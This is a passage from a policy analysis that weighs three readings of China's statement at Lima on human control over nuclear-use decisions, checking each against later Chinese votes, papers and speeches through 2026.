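| 2023, Security Council and defence ministry | Called for human control of AI and "relevant" weapons | Weakly against | For | No bearing |
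| 2023, US Political Declaration | Did not endorse it | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing |
| September 2024, Seoul | Did not join a broader text on nuclear decisions | Weakly for | Weakly against | No bearing |
| **After Lima** | | | | |
| November 2025, white paper | Repeated the general formula and left out Lima in its nuclear and AI sections | Against | For | For |
| December 2025, resolution on AI in nuclear command | Abstained | Weakly against | No bearing | Weakly for |
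| December 2025, resolution on military AI | Probably voted in favour | No bearing | Weakly for | No bearing |
| February 2026, Conference on Disarmament | Discussed AI and nuclear policy separately, without citing Lima | Weakly against | No bearing | Weakly for |
| July 2026, World AI Conference in Shanghai | Xi called for AI to be "always under human control" | No bearing | For | No bearing |

The reading of the Lima statement as a new Chinese commitment has the weakest support. The best evidence for it is that China refused to endorse one text in September and affirmed another in November, but the two texts had different terms. After Lima, China does not appear to have promoted the sentence on human control as it promotes no first use, even in its most important nuclear policy paper in two decades.

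The interpretation that China had long held this view explains the statement's content well. Chinese officials used nearly the same general language in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Xi's words in Shanghai reappeared almost unchanged in Xinhua's account of his meeting with Trump four months later, which suggests a standard phrase more than a concession to the American president. The interpretation explains less well why Beijing so rarely expressed the view about nuclear weapons specifically. India did so in one sentence while abstaining.

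Reading the statement as a bilateral gesture explains China's reluctance to repeat it, but this reading relies heavily on what China did not say, and China may have had many other reasons for not repeating it. Most likely, Beijing already believed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and it said so in explicitly nuclear terms in Lima because the statement was short, general and useful in its relations with Washington. If so, China's nuclear policy did not change, but its diplomacy changed a little because Xi endorsed something his officials had only implied.

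These scores would change if China repeated the sentence in a paper for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or in a joint statement with Russia or France, which would be evidence of a new commitment. Chinese support for a successor to Mexico's resolution would also be evidence of one, particularly if the successor kept the demand for human control over the whole command system.

China's vote on part of the 2025 text could be even more informative. Switzerland abstained on one paragraph of the preamble while voting for the resolution as a whole, so at least some of the text came to a separate vote. If the paragraph that quotes the Lima statement also had a separate vote and China supported it, that would considerably strengthen the old-view reading. An abstention on that paragraph would be harder to attribute to the resolution's breadth than an abstention on the whole text, because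 Beijing would have been unwilling to endorse its own words when another country repeated them.
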